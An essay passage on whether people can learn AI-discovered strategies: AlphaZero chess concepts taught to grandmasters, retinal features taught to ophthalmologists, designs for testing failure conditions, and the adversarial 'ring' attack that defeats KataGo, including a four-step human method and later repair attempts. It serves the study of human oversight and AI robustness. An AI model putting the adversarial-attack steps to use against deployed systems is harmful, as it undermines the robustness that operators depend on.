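Here v is the list of weights, z⁺(t) is the list of activations t moves into the chosen line, z⁻(t) is the same for the rejected line, and T is the length of the lines. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring their signs. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so that the concept depends on only a few activations. (A list of zeros would satisfy the inequality as it stands, so a useful solution also needs some margin between the two sides.)

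For example, a Nim program with only three activations plays from heaps of 3, 4 and 5. It reduces the heap of 3 to 1 and rejects two other moves.

| Position after the move | Objects | Heaps | Powers with an odd count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5 (chosen) | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 4 (rejected) | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 4, 5 (rejected) | 9 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the chosen position has to score at least 1 more than each rejected one. The first two rows differ only in the last column, so that column needs a weight of −1 or lower. The smallest weights that satisfy both comparisons are 0, 0 and −1, which amount to the concept "leave as few odd powers as possible". If the program had rejected only the move to 4, 5, the concept "leave more heaps" would have fitted just as well. Schut and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by comparing AlphaZero's choice with several rejected lines, some of which branch off a few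 moves later. When AlphaZero seems to have chosen a line to prevent something, they reverse the inequality.

The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of chess strength, which predicts a score of about 61% for the stronger version. Any concept behind the disagreement probably emerged late in training, so it is likely to be advanced.

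Once the researchers have the weights, they can search for other positions in which AlphaZero's chosen line scores higher than a rejected line at every step. Each position is an example of the concept and can be used as a chess puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution. In one, White has a queen and rook lined up against an exposed black king, and most players would capture a pawn to press the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This takes time and gives Black a chance to reorganise, but according to Schut and colleagues it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

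### Filtering out concepts that are useless or familiar

Many of the directions found in this way are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues apply two filters. The first tests whether another network can learn the concept from example positions. For this student network, they use the latest version of AlphaZero saved during training that agrees with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They train the student to imitate the final version on some of these positions, then check how often the two choose the same move on the rest.

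This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues link that figure to the rule for choosing the student. Some concepts may therefore have been removed because no version of AlphaZero was unfamiliar enough with them to serve as the student, rather than because a student failed to learn them.

After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the students that did learn reached a level that AlphaZero had needed 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play to reach. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, and even on the random positions they did worse than students trained on a concept. The concept examples therefore also taught something about good chess in general, and they could do the same for people who study them.

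The second filter asks whether the concept is new to people. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each. They then tried to rebuild the concept's weights from k of these directions at a time:

novelty = (error using human games) − (error using AlphaZero's games)

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

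They also counted how many independent directions each set of games covered. In one late layer with 16,384 activations, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, although the difference is only about 5%.

A concept can pass the novelty filter even if grandmasters already know it. They may know a plan but seldom use it because their opponents avoid the positions where it applies. The filter also sets no minimum difference, so a concept can pass if AlphaZero's games explain it only slightly better than human games do. The players' comments are better evidence of novelty. They called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural".

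### Teaching the grandmasters

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

1. The grandmaster solved the first set of puzzles without help.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with the lines of play that AlphaZero's search had calculated.
3. The grandmaster solved a new set of puzzles for the same concepts, again without help.

Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They never told the players which puzzles belonged together and gave no explanation in words, partly because a written explanation can itself be wrong. The players also described their thinking in their own words. The published scores are as follows:

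| Player | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), gives only percentages. It lists the fourth player's second score as 44%, or 7 of 16. The published table gives 7 of 15 but still lists the gain as 6 percentage points, which matches a score out of 16. Adding up the players' scores gives a rise from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%), or to 24 of 52 (46%) using the preprint's figures. Neither version reports these totals.

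All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

### A concept that one player seems to have learned

Schut and colleagues describe one concept in detail. The player who studied it solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, the player developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the shelter around Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points of material for six by the standard count, and still come out ahead. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

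In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The player missed this idea too but later explained it well, saying that the queen stops a knight move, protects a pawn and supports the coming pawn advance, which the player called "not natural".

It isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that both use short-term threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but they say this may not capture the whole concept. They also calculated how the concept relates to concepts people have already named, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Without a clearer definition, nobody can write puzzles that show whether a player has learned the concept or a different rule. A player who has learned "look for a quiet move that invites a weakness" may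 solve some of the puzzles without having learned what AlphaZero's examples share.

Two correct answers out of four are also weak evidence that this player learned anything. Suppose the player could already solve exactly two of the eight puzzles. A random split into two sets of four would put both in the second set 21% of the time (15 of the 70 possible splits), and the score would then rise from 0 to 2 without any learning.

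In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also describe a concept that a player did not learn, and report that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but rejected it. A score of zero does not distinguish these players, who saw the idea but judged it differently, from players who never considered the move and may lack the idea altogether.

A chess blogger makes a related objection in the post on Lichess. Players often know an idea and see that it is available, but miss one critical move in the calculation or misjudge which of several ideas matters most. For example, choosing the bishop move for AlphaZero's reasons requires seeing a queen sacrifice four moves later and noticing that it works only with the pawn on h6. On this view, the grandmasters may have missed some solutions because they calculate less well than AlphaZero, rather than because they lacked its concepts.

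Asking players to list every move they considered would help separate these cases. If lessons made AlphaZero's move appear on more lists, the players would have learned to notice the idea. If it was already on most lists and they chose it more often, they would have learned to judge it better, or perhaps only to guess what AlphaZero would play. The marking in the preprint is stricter than counting matching moves, because a right move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. This guards against lucky guesses but relies more on the marker's judgement, so the marker should not know whether an answer was given before or after the lesson.

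### How strong the evidence is

A standard significance test on the totals, 13 of 52 and 24 of 51, gives a p-value of about 0.02. That test assumes the 103 answers are independent, but they came from only four people, and each person's answers are likely to cluster. A player may solve several puzzles with the same idea, or miss several in one session because of tiredness. Other ways of counting give much weaker results, as these calculations from the published scores show.

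| What is counted | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 25% to 47% | 0.02 |
| All answers except player 1's | 33% to 49% | 0.14 |
| Concepts | 8 up, 2 down, 3 unchanged | 0.11 |
| Players | 4 up, 0 down | 0.125 |

The last two rows use sign tests, which ignore the size of each change and so miss some real effects. With only four experts, the test in the last row cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05 even if all four improve. Using the sizes of the gains makes the test more sensitive but also fragile. A t-test on the four players' gains gives a p-value of 0.045 if the fourth player scored 7 of 15 and 0.058 if the score was 7 of 16, so whether the result counts as significant would depend on one missing puzzle.

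Schut and colleagues report a significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles for the concepts, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Eight scores rose, two fell and three stayed the same. For those changes to average 0.85, they must vary enough between concepts to give a standard error of at least 0.32. The 95% confidence interval would then run from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles or be wider still, whereas the published standard error implies about 0.6 to 1.1.

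The study also had no comparison group, so the gains may have come from something other than the concepts. Schut and colleagues mention that the lessons may have primed players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves. They think this is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. But by the third phase each player had seen 12 or 16 solutions and could have noticed that the natural move was often wrong. A player undecided between three plausible moves could then rule out the most natural one, which would raise the chance of picking AlphaZero's move from 33% to 50% without any grasp of the concept. That gain of 17 percentage points is close to the 22 points in the study.

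Puzzle difficulty could also have affected the scores. Random division makes the two sets equally hard on average, but with four puzzles per concept, one set could easily end up harder by chance. Each grandmaster also studied different concepts, so nobody can tell whether the first player gained most because of the player, the concepts or the puzzles. That player had the lowest starting score, and so the most room to improve.

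Schut and colleagues scored grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's own moves. They point out that AlphaZero aims for the best play, while people can exploit an opponent's limited skill, time or energy. A grandmaster who rejected AlphaZero's move for one that would be harder for a human opponent to handle would have received no credit.

One person can sometimes be enough to show that learning took place. An amateur beat a top Go program with an attack he had learned from another program, and he could hardly have done that by luck. But the grandmasters already solved a quarter of their puzzles before the lesson, so many more answers are needed to show that the lesson caused a later success.

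In the summary of the published paper, Schut and colleagues call their test with grandmasters "a preliminary human study" and a proof of concept, and in the text they say that statistical conclusions would require a larger study. The results make it plausible that the grandmasters learned something from AlphaZero's lines, but do not establish that they learned the concepts.

### A better test with the same number of puzzles

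No one appears to have repeated the chess study with other players. Another team could do so without access to AlphaZero, because Schut and colleagues published the puzzles from the experiment. The team could also rule out most of the alternative explanations without asking more of each player:

1. Give each player six concepts and choose three of them at random to teach.
2. Have the player try four puzzles for each of the three, then study AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles.
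3. Test the player on 24 new puzzles in mixed order, four for each of the six concepts.
4. Compare the player's scores on the taught and untaught concepts.

Schut and colleagues say that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles. This total must include the first set twice, since the players saw it again during the lesson. Counted the same way, the new design uses 48 puzzles.

A general lesson such as "distrust the natural move" would help equally with taught and untaught concepts, so it could not create a difference in performance between them. Neither could practice, growing confidence or familiarity with the format. If different players learn different concepts, each puzzle will test a taught concept for some players and an untaught one for others, which evens out differences in difficulty. The design could underestimate learning if the concepts overlap, and the student networks' improvement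 on random positions suggests they might.

Choosing the concepts at random also solves much of the statistical problem. There are 20 ways to pick three concepts out of six, so with four players there are 20⁴ = 160,000 equally likely ways to assign the lessons. The researchers can calculate the difference in scores under each assignment and see how often it is at least as large as the one they observed. This test remains valid even if each player's answers are closely related to one another. However, it only supports a conclusion about these four players, not about grandmasters in general.

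Four players would still be too few for a reliable result. If teaching a concept raises the success rate from 25% to 45%, a study with four players would have about a 55% chance of detecting the improvement, and one with eight would have about an 84% chance. Both chances would be lower if the calculation included differences between concepts. Since top players have little time, the researchers could recruit strong grandmasters below world-championship level, as long as these players also find the puzzles unfamiliar.

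Two further changes would make the scores easier to interpret. The researchers could add six positions in which the natural move is best, to identify players who have learned only to avoid natural moves. They could also play out each puzzle to check the answer key and give credit for every move that does as well as AlphaZero's.

Testing only a handful of experts also makes it harder to share their answers. Schut and colleagues withheld the players' individual solutions to protect their privacy, and with four famous participants, even anonymous answers might be recognisable. Other researchers therefore can't re-mark the answers or check which puzzles each player solved. A future study could ask players in advance for permission to release their answers, or let an independent researcher analyse them in confidence.

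### Telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the eye

Medical imaging offers a second case in which an AI system can do something that experts cannot. In 2018 a team led by Ryan Poplin reported that a neural network could tell whether a patient was male or female from a fundus photograph, which shows the retina at the back of the eye, including its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Ophthalmologists use these photographs to diagnose disease and have no reason to look for the patient's sex in them, because the medical record already states it.

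*Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports that the network achieved an area under the curve of 97%. Given one photograph of a man and one of a woman, it would rank them correctly 97% of the time. Dieck and colleagues noted that nobody had yet replicated the result.

*Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a model that clinicians built without writing code, using 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank health study. It identified sex correctly in 86.5% of the UK Biobank photographs, with an area under the curve of 93%. On 252 photographs from an eye hospital, its accuracy fell to 78.6%. It did worse when disease affected the fovea, the area of sharpest vision (69.4%), than when the eye was healthy (85.4%). What people learn from such a model may therefore also fail on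 diseased eyes, so a test of their understanding should include photographs of diseased eyes.

Ophthalmologists cannot match these models without training. They performed poorly when Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) had them attempt the task, which suggests that the differences are not obvious even to people who look at retinas every day.

Ipek Oruç's group in Vancouver then tried to find out what the differences were and teach them. According to the study's abstract, which Bownds (2023) reproduces in *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers*, the work had four phases:

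1. The researchers trained a neural network to recognise a patient's sex.
2. They studied images that highlighted what influenced the network, and wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female eyes.
3. They measured all 14 in a separate set of photographs, where nine showed significant differences.
4. They measured those nine in a further set, where five held up.

In male eyes, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker. Testing each idea twice on new photographs was sensible, because a difference that does not exist will pass one test at the 5% level about once in 20 tries, but two tests only about once in 400.

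The researchers then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists' scores were 2.63 standard deviations higher (p < 0.001). Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) reports that non-experts also improved.

An effect of 2.63 standard deviations is very large, but it could still leave the ophthalmologists well short of the network's accuracy. People who are all guessing get similar scores, so the standard deviation is small. On a test of 50 photographs, for example, guessing gives a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a rise of 2.63 standard deviations would take the average from 50% to about 69%.

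This study gives stronger evidence of learning than the chess study. It tested more than six times as many experts, the chance level was known, and answers were checked against the patient's recorded sex, which does not depend on the network. The researchers had also put the features into words and checked that they were real before teaching them. However, the reported gain compares the same people before and after training, so it includes anything they learned just from practising on photographs.

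The ophthalmologists' improvement also doesn't show that they learned to use the same signs as the network. The researchers used the network for inspiration, and it may rely mainly on other signs. This doesn't matter if the aim is to teach people a reliable way to read photographs, but it matters a great deal if they are to supervise the network, because they might expect it to fail where the signs they learned fail and miss its real weaknesses.

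Later work has moved towards questions with a medical use. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) looks for differences in how diabetes damages the retinas of men and women, which could help doctors detect the damage earlier. *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery* (2024) studies age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. A network sorted retinal scans into clusters by shared features. Two teams of retinal specialists then independently described what the scans in each cluster had in common.

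The two-team method would also suit AlphaZero's concepts. Two groups of grandmasters could each study the same examples and write down what the examples have in common. A third group could then use each description to sort new positions into those that show the concept and those that don't. If both descriptions led to the same accurate sorting, the concept would have a definition that people can teach and test.

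For the retinal features, researchers could darken the area around the optic disc in a photograph of a woman's eye, leave everything else unchanged, and ask trained ophthalmologists and the network to classify both versions as male or female. Ophthalmologists who use that feature should say "male" more often for the darker version. If the network's answer stays the same, the ophthalmologists have learned a real difference between the sexes but not one the network relies on.

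## Testing whether people can say when the strategy fails

A test of whether people know when a strategy fails needs questions on which following it is a mistake. The strategy works on most transfer questions, so a learner who always follows it gets full marks on them. Similarly, a test on healthy eyes alone cannot show whether ophthalmologists would wrongly apply what they have learned to diseased ones.

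### Three kinds of failure condition

A strategy can fail because the situation doesn't meet its requirements. In Nim, the balancing strategy works only from an unbalanced position. The examiner can ask which move wins from heaps of 1, 4 and 5 against best play, and the correct answer is that none does. A learner who remembers the lesson as "leave two equal heaps" may confidently reduce the 5 to 4. The opponent then clears the heap of 1 and wins.

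A strategy can also fail because the goal has changed. For example, in the version of Nim where taking the last object loses, a player facing heaps of 1, 1 and 2 should reduce the 2 to 1 instead of removing it, which is the right move in ordinary Nim. But the strategy still works for much of the game. From 3, 4 and 5, the right move in both versions is to reduce the 3 to 1, because the correct moves differ only when the ordinary strategy would leave no heap larger than one. A learner who abandons the strategy as soon as the goal changes has learned the exception too broadly.

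Finally, a strategy can fail because an opponent or environment adapts. Balancing wins against every reply, but a trick that exploits one opponent's habit can fail if the habit changes. Suppose a Nim program always takes one object from a largest heap. From 1, 4 and 5, a player can reduce the 5 to 4, wait for the program to leave 1, 3 and 4, and then win by reducing the 4 to 2. If a programmer corrects the habit, the program will remove the heap of 1 instead and the trick will lose. This happens to experts too. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top Go player, lost the first game of a match against the program KataGo. He said that its unusual second move had made a month of preparation useless, according to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

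### Refusals, planted faults and open questions

The simplest test lets learners reject the strategy by choosing an answer such as "no move wins". This option has to appear on every question, since otherwise its presence would reveal the answer.

In another form of test, the examiner plants a fault in a proposed plan. Suppose a program has moved from 3, 4, 5 to 1, 4, 5 and lists its replies to three possible moves:

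- If the opponent clears the 1, reduce the 5 to 4.
- If the opponent reduces the 5 to 2, reduce the 4 to 3.
- If the opponent reduces the 5 to 3, reduce the 4 to 3.

The last reply is wrong because it leaves 1, 3 and 3, which lets the opponent win by clearing the 1. The player should reduce the 4 to 2 instead. The examiner should ask for the faulty step and a correction, because a learner who only says "something is wrong" may be guessing.

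Planted faults are most useful when they resemble mistakes that AI systems make. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment with errors in four of an AI's claims about data. In two of them, the code calculated the right number but the sentence misreported it. In the other two, the code left out a filtering step, so the number was wrong. Readers can catch the first kind by comparing the sentence with the result, but to catch the second they have to notice the missing step. A test with only one kind would give little evidence of whether readers can catch the other.

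People can also miss a fault because they never looked for one. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) therefore told business users to distrust an AI's analysis and paid them for doing so. People who still miss faults under those conditions probably can't find them. In a pilot for *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), some of the five participants finished so quickly that the researchers suspected shallow reading. An examiner can record how long people take, but experts may also answer quickly.

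That pilot also led the researchers to add a group who saw the AI's recommendation with no explanation. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) has no such group. Its 129 students each checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems, some with planted errors, in one of four formats that all showed the reasoning. This design can show which format helps people find errors, but not whether any format is better than the answer alone.

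The examiner should ask an open question, such as "When would this strategy give you no winning move?", before showing any of these cases, because each case would be a hint. Answering the open question is also the part of the test most like a supervisor's job, which includes warning others about a failure before anyone encounters it.

### Counting false alarms as well as misses

A learner can catch every planted fault by rejecting every plan. The test therefore needs sound plans as well as faulty ones, for example ten of each, and the examiner has to count how many of each kind a learner rejects.

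| | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Difference in rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 points |
| Learner B | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 60 points |

Learner A catches more faults but hardly distinguishes faulty plans from sound ones. This weakness matters even more at work, where faults are usually rarer than in a test. If 50 of 1,000 plans are faulty and both learners' rates stay the same, A will reject 45 faulty plans and 760 sound ones, while B will reject 35 and 95. B lets ten more faults through but rejects 665 fewer sound plans. A would be the better supervisor only if missing a fault did more than about 66 times as much harm as rejecting a sound plan.

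An explanation can change these rates without teaching readers anything. If it makes them more suspicious of every plan, they will catch more faults but also reject more sound plans. Researchers should report both rates for the explanation and comparison groups.

### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up a few features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Half of those who had the model saw the weights, and the others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same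 predicted prices, except for one apartment for which the two versions of the model predicted different prices.

The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers therefore ended the test with two apartments that the model would badly overprice, each with one bedroom and two or three bathrooms. A participant who noticed the problem would give an estimate well below the model's.

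In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output (p < 0.001). But on the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights of either model corrected the mistake less than people who didn't. The table shows how much less they corrected it, in standard deviations calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | People compared | Reduction in correction | p-value |
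|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 998 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 598 | 0.34 | < 0.001 |
| 3. Own estimates first | 802 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 4. No warning | 397 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |
| 4. Warning about unusual apartments | 403 | 0.00 | 0.996 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this. When a warning pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, people corrected the model more, and those who saw the weights did as well as those who didn't. On an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, the warning reduced the gap between the two groups from about 0.35 to 0.17 standard deviations. The remaining gap was not significant (p = 0.10), but it could be real.

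Greater trust is a less likely cause of the harm. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. But this difference appeared only in the first experiment, and the harm appeared in both.

The third experiment is harder to interpret. Participants estimated all the prices themselves before they knew there would be a model, which may have made them notice the odd apartments. They also had a shorter training phase, without the model, and never had to predict its output. Any of these changes could have removed the harm.

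People could have foreseen the mistake from the weights alone, which the researchers had used to work out which apartments the model would overprice. They did not ask participants to do the same, so the experiments do not show how many could have. Asking an open-ended question before the test, such as "What kind of apartment would this model overprice?", would have measured this directly.

### Finding a misleading cue

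A model can also give right answers for a bad reason. An image classifier may learn to recognise a disease from a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, and it will fail when the tag is missing or appears on the wrong picture. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations help people discover such a cue.

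The researchers trained models on pictures in which a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background marked one category. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the model had placed in other categories. They counted the model as flawed if adding the cue moved more than 85% of those pictures into the category it marked, and as sound if every cue moved fewer than 10%. Because they knew which models were flawed, they could reliably check people's answers.

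Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, then judged models that identified dog breeds. They rated whether they would recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups that there might be a misleading cue. People saw either no explanation or one of three kinds: highlights on the pixels that mattered, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or the training pictures that had most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

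| Explanation | Sound model, uninformed | Flawed model, uninformed | Sound model, informed | Flawed model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed people to clearly reject the flawed model, and that only concept scores led informed people to do so. Concept scores depend heavily on prior knowledge because someone has to name a concept before the method can score it, and a user who doesn't suspect the tag won't name it.

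Uninformed people may have been somewhat suspicious of the flawed model. With highlights or concept scores, their median rating was 4 for the sound model and 3 for the flawed one. However, informed people with no explanation rated the flawed model higher than the sound one, so a one-point difference between medians may mean little. A rating also doesn't show whether someone found the cue. Asking people to name the cue, and scoring only that answer, would be a stricter test.

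The researchers separately measured how easily the highlights could cause a false alarm. They gave pictures containing the cue to sound models, which did not rely on it, and compared the resulting highlights with an ideal picture that marked only the cue. For dog breeds with a tag, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.81, where 1 is identical, so even a careful reader of the highlights could reject a sound model.

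*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully, that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. It proposes a score for the explanations themselves, which can show that an explanation contains a sign of the fault but not that people will notice it.

### Faults in computer code

Recent studies of programming have had mixed results. *Beyond the Traceback* (2026) compared standard error messages with versions rewritten by language models. Programmers found the rewritten messages clearer, more helpful and less tiring to read, especially those in a practical style, but there was no matching improvement in their debugging.

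*XSearch* (2026) reports that explanations helped developers choose between plausible pieces of code, only one of which did what a request asked. In one example, the wrong piece failed to overwrite existing entries. The explanations linked each part of the request to the lines that carried it out, which made a missing part easier to see. One group of users with these explanations chose correctly 85% of the time, more often than expert users without them. But the researchers were testing their own tool, and people could see the explanations as they chose. One piece was also always correct, so nobody had to say that all the candidates were faulty.

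The explanations in *XSearch* and the warning about unusual apartments may both have helped by directing people to the place that needed checking. A standard error message already does much of this, so a clearer version would have less to add. Researchers could test this by giving one group a general explanation of a faulty plan and another group only a marker on the step to check. They should also mark some sound steps, because otherwise people could find every fault by trusting the marker.

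### A weakness in Go programs that players had missed

In all these studies the researchers already knew the fault, because they had planted it or chosen cases that would expose it. Go provides an example of a failure condition that nobody seems to have known about. Players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better than any human. People had been using it to practise and analyse games since 2019.

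Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo. It played KataGo repeatedly and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked that tactic and trained again, and the new version found a different weakness. The new version lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds and captures the ring of stones KataGo has formed.

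This attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a measure of how much the program searches before each move. Even at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home equipment, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacking program loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because it found a condition under which KataGo's way of judging positions fails.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture, so an explanation based on it would have been confident and wrong.

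Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the research team's Go expert, studied the attacking program's games and learned to carry out the attack himself, without a computer's help:

1. Set up a small group and let the program surround it with a ring of stones.
2. Surround the ring.
3. Make sure of the capture before the program sees the danger.
4. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

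He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a public Go server, a version of KataGo. He also won after giving it head starts of three, five and nine stones. Wang and colleagues say that a human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each.

This is much stronger evidence of learning than the grandmasters' puzzle scores, although it comes from one person who helped with the research. Even if Pelrine could have won one game in ten by ordinary play, the chance of winning at least 14 of 15 would be less than one in a trillion, and one in ten is a generous assumption. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin beat KataGo 2–1 in a July 2026 match with a head start of two stones. He said afterwards that he still could not be sure of beating it consistently with that advantage.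 Pelrine gave KataGo a head start of nine stones, although he played a different version.

Pelrine had to adapt the attack to different programs and starting positions, so he was not replaying a memorised sequence of moves. Other players have since used it against several more programs. People can therefore learn a machine-found strategy from examples alone and use it unaided. It probably helped that this strategy's aim is easy to state and that every game shows whether it worked, neither of which was true of AlphaZero's chess concepts.

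A player can win these games without knowing when the attack fails. For example, the attacking program won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and a human opponent who sees the ring forming can usually defend against it. An examiner could ask players to predict, before each game, whether the attack will work on a given board against a given opponent.

The case also shows that a test of failure conditions can cover only the failures its examiner knows about. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although professionals had used KataGo for years. An examiner who had asked those professionals when KataGo's judgement fails would have left the ring out of the answer key. A learner who catches every planted fault has shown only that they can catch faults of those kinds. Before writing the questions, the examiner can reduce this problem by having another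 program search for ways to defeat the strategy, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Attempts to repair the programs

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which such an attack was under way. The original attack then almost completely stopped working. But Wang and colleagues retrained the attacking program against a May 2023 version of KataGo, and the retrained program won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

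Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first defence trained KataGo in nine rounds, each against a newly trained attacker. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small areas of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. New ring attacks defeated the later versions and both defences.

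| Repair | Visits per move | Games won by a new ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, the research institute FAR.AI's account of the work, reports that the attack on the December 2023 version won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate team combined the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024). Tseng and colleagues describe that program as more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. Their own tests stop at May 2024, so later versions of KataGo may resist better.

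They also found a new weakness that does not involve rings. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules against repeating a position then forbid the recapture its play depended on. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

The new ring attacks differ from the old ones in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say people find all of them about equally easy to defend against. The retrained programs could handle the rings they had practised on but not the variations. A learner may likewise recognise a failure only in the form the lesson showed, so questions about failure conditions should also include other forms. In Nim, a learner who has seen that 1, 4 and 5 offers no winning move should also have to judge 2, 4 and 6, which has none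 either. The next question could be 3, 5 and 7, which looks similar but can be won by reducing the 3 to 2, the 5 to 4 or the 7 to 6.

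## Testing whether people can state, remember and pass on the strategy

A player who finds a winning move from 3, 5 and 7 may be unable to explain the method to a colleague, or may forget it within a week. Either would be a problem for someone who approves a strategy for others to use. Examiners can ask people to state the strategy in their own words, test them again later, and have them teach it to someone else.

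Each check provides information that correct performance alone does not. A written statement shows which rule learners think they are following, which may differ from the rule that best fits their moves. A delayed test shows whether they still remember the strategy some time after the lesson. Having them teach it shows whether they can explain enough of the strategy for another person to use it.

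### Marking written statements

A well-written statement can say little about the strategy, so the examiner should decide what a good one must contain before reading any. For Nim, the list could include what to aim for, why it works, what happens if the position is already balanced, and what changes if the player who takes the last object loses.

| Statement | Aim | Reason | Balanced start | Changed goal |
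|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Make the powers of two pair up after your move." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "Pair up the powers of two. The other player has to break a pair, and you can always repair it. If they are paired on your turn, you're stuck." | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Keep the heaps in harmony so that your opponent runs out of good options." | No | No | No | No |

At least two people should mark each statement independently, without knowing which group its writer was in. The examiner can then calculate Cohen's kappa from their marks:

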